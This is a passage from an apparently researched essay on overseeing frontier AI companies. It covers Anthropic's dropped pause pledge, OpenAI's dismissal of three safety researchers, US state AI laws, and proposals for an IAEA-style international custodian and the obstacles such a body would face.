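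Critics consider this a retreat from the company's mission. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, organised a statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the February decision, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by ABC News, thinks the real test of such a company comes when the public benefit is costly. A promise to pause sets that kind of test because it deliberately commits the company to a costly step.

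Anthropic announced the change, so it was an open decision and not drift. The trust had not yet filled a majority of the board seats when Anthropic dropped the pledge, because the last of its directors to join, Vas Narasimhan, arrived only in April 2026. The trustees may have agreed with the decision, or they may have objected and lacked the votes. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the trust has no duty to publish its advice.

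OpenAI's test concerned the people who challenge a company from inside. On 9 October 2026 it announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account as well as OpenAI's, which was that an investigation had found breaches of its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

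The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has good reasons to control who sends secrets to outsiders, but it can also enforce its rules more strictly against people whose messages embarrass it. Deciding between them would require the investigation's records and a comparison with how OpenAI treated similar breaches by staff who did not work on safety. The case also shows that outside review depends on insiders, because METR's evaluators can learn much more if employees answer them frankly, and employees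 will be less frank if they think an answer could get them fired. METR did publish a critical report on OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents 13 days after the announcement, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

State laws are beginning to take some of these choices away from companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require such reports within 72 hours. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

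The Illinois audits will be the first regular, compulsory outside reviews of AI companies under an American state law. Researchers could use them to collect data on what the auditors find each year and how long each fault goes unfixed. They should also record who chooses and pays each auditor, because the nuclear industry created a conflict of interest when it chose the mock attackers for its own plants.

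### Proposals for an international custodian

In 2023 Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's leaders, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for the most advanced AI. A body modelled on the IAEA would also take on its internal rules, though the comparison usually refers to its inspections. The IAEA's statute gives the director general a four-year term but does not limit reappointment, and Sigvard Eklund held the post for 20 years.

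The IAEA's statute forbids staff to take instructions from governments, and an outside auditor checks the agency's accounts. The agency organises peer reviews of its members' regulators, but the statute requires none of the agency itself. The statute is also hard to amend. Members approved a larger governing board in 1999, but more than 25 years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

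*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would forbid training runs that use more than a set amount of computing and would track AI chips to check compliance. The draft is most detailed about what inspectors should look for. A numerical limit gives companies less room to influence inspectors' decisions, but it does not protect the inspectors themselves from pressure.

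*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group behind ControlAI, would create an international commission to set limits on AI, a joint research laboratory and a tribunal to settle disputes. Of the devices that have protected guardian bodies elsewhere, an independent court is the one most AI proposals leave out. The US consumer finance bureau, for example, recovered part of its funding only through the courts.

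*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether it did so properly. Members would not import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries or export AI chips to those countries. As with the money-laundering lists, a bad review would cost a country money, but assessors might find it easier to check a country's laws than how it applied them.

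The United Nations has created a scientific panel on AI with 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel publishes a yearly assessment. It does not carry out inspections and cannot issue orders, so it is not a guardian body, but it could give one an outside opinion on how the dangers of AI are changing.

The newest proposal comes from the industry. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Each company would bear the burden of showing that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The limits would change over time, making them a series of expiring prohibitions.

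They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Four days later Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published his company's figures and offered to work on the idea. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought using it would push companies toward training methods that add abilities without improving the score.

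The dispute matters for the design of a custodian because someone must choose the test texts, keep them secret, run the measurement and decide whether the safeguards are good enough. If the companies do this themselves, they assess their own work, as the Board of Veterans' Appeals did when its own reviewers produced its accuracy score.

Talks between governments are further from a written design. In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its account, China called for keeping AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice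 of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. None of the announcements named a custodian, so there are no terms, budget or removal rules to examine. The incident channel could become a first source of shared facts if both sides use it.

### How an AI custodian's position would differ

The custodian of an AI settlement would oversee a few very rich companies. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic alone had $131 billion on hand in 2026, enough to fund the IAEA's regular budget of roughly half a billion dollars a year for about 260 years. A company with that much money can easily outspend its overseer on lawyers and studies.

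The small number of companies would also make drift hard to detect. The study of last-minute drug approvals drew on more than 1,000 decisions. If five companies each submitted four important models a year, a custodian would need about 50 years to make as many. Outsiders would have to examine individual decisions closely, because the statistical methods used to detect the effect of the drug agency's deadlines would be nearly useless.

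Experts would be scarce, and most would have worked, or hope to work, for a company under inspection. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, but they can also recruit from navies, universities and dozens of power companies. Much of the knowledge about the most advanced AI models exists only inside the few companies that build them. Cuéllar's move shows that the companies want people with legal and diplomatic skills too, so a custodian could lose its negotiators as easily as its engineers.

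The technology would change much faster than the rules. Suppose that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After five years, developers would need only 1/243 of the original computing, so a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ to keep prohibiting systems with that ability. A custodian that kept applying the original limit would be following its rules while the danger it was meant to prevent grew. Nuclear inspectors seldom face this form of goal displacement because reactor designs last for decades. The custodian would need the power to change its own limits, but that power would also give companies and governments a reason to lobby it every year.

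Secrecy would restrict several devices. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and seal a container, but anyone with access to a finished AI model can copy it onto a few drives, so companies would want inspectors to see as little as possible. Governments would also want to hide their military uses of AI from each other. The custodian would be able to publish less of its reasoning than a central bank does, and its outside reviewers might need security clearances from the governments whose conduct they were judging.

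Failures would seldom be visible, as with other rare harms. The incident reports that new American state laws require could provide a more frequent measure, although a rise in reports could mean either more danger or more honest reporting.

Member states could withhold money, as they can from the IAEA, but the conflict of interest would be greater. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises accept inspections only voluntarily, so some of the IAEA's largest funders are not the countries it mainly inspects. Under an AI settlement, the United States and China would probably be the largest funders and also have the most to inspect. Either could delay its contribution during an investigation into its own companies, and could also withhold chip records and visas.

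Finally, the settlement might have to last for generations. If officials stayed seven years on average, a custodian would replace its staff about seven times in 50 years. Anthropic's trust lost four of its five original members in about three years. The people who negotiated the agreement would be gone long before it ended, and their successors would know the original danger only from documents, perhaps after decades in which nothing had gone wrong.
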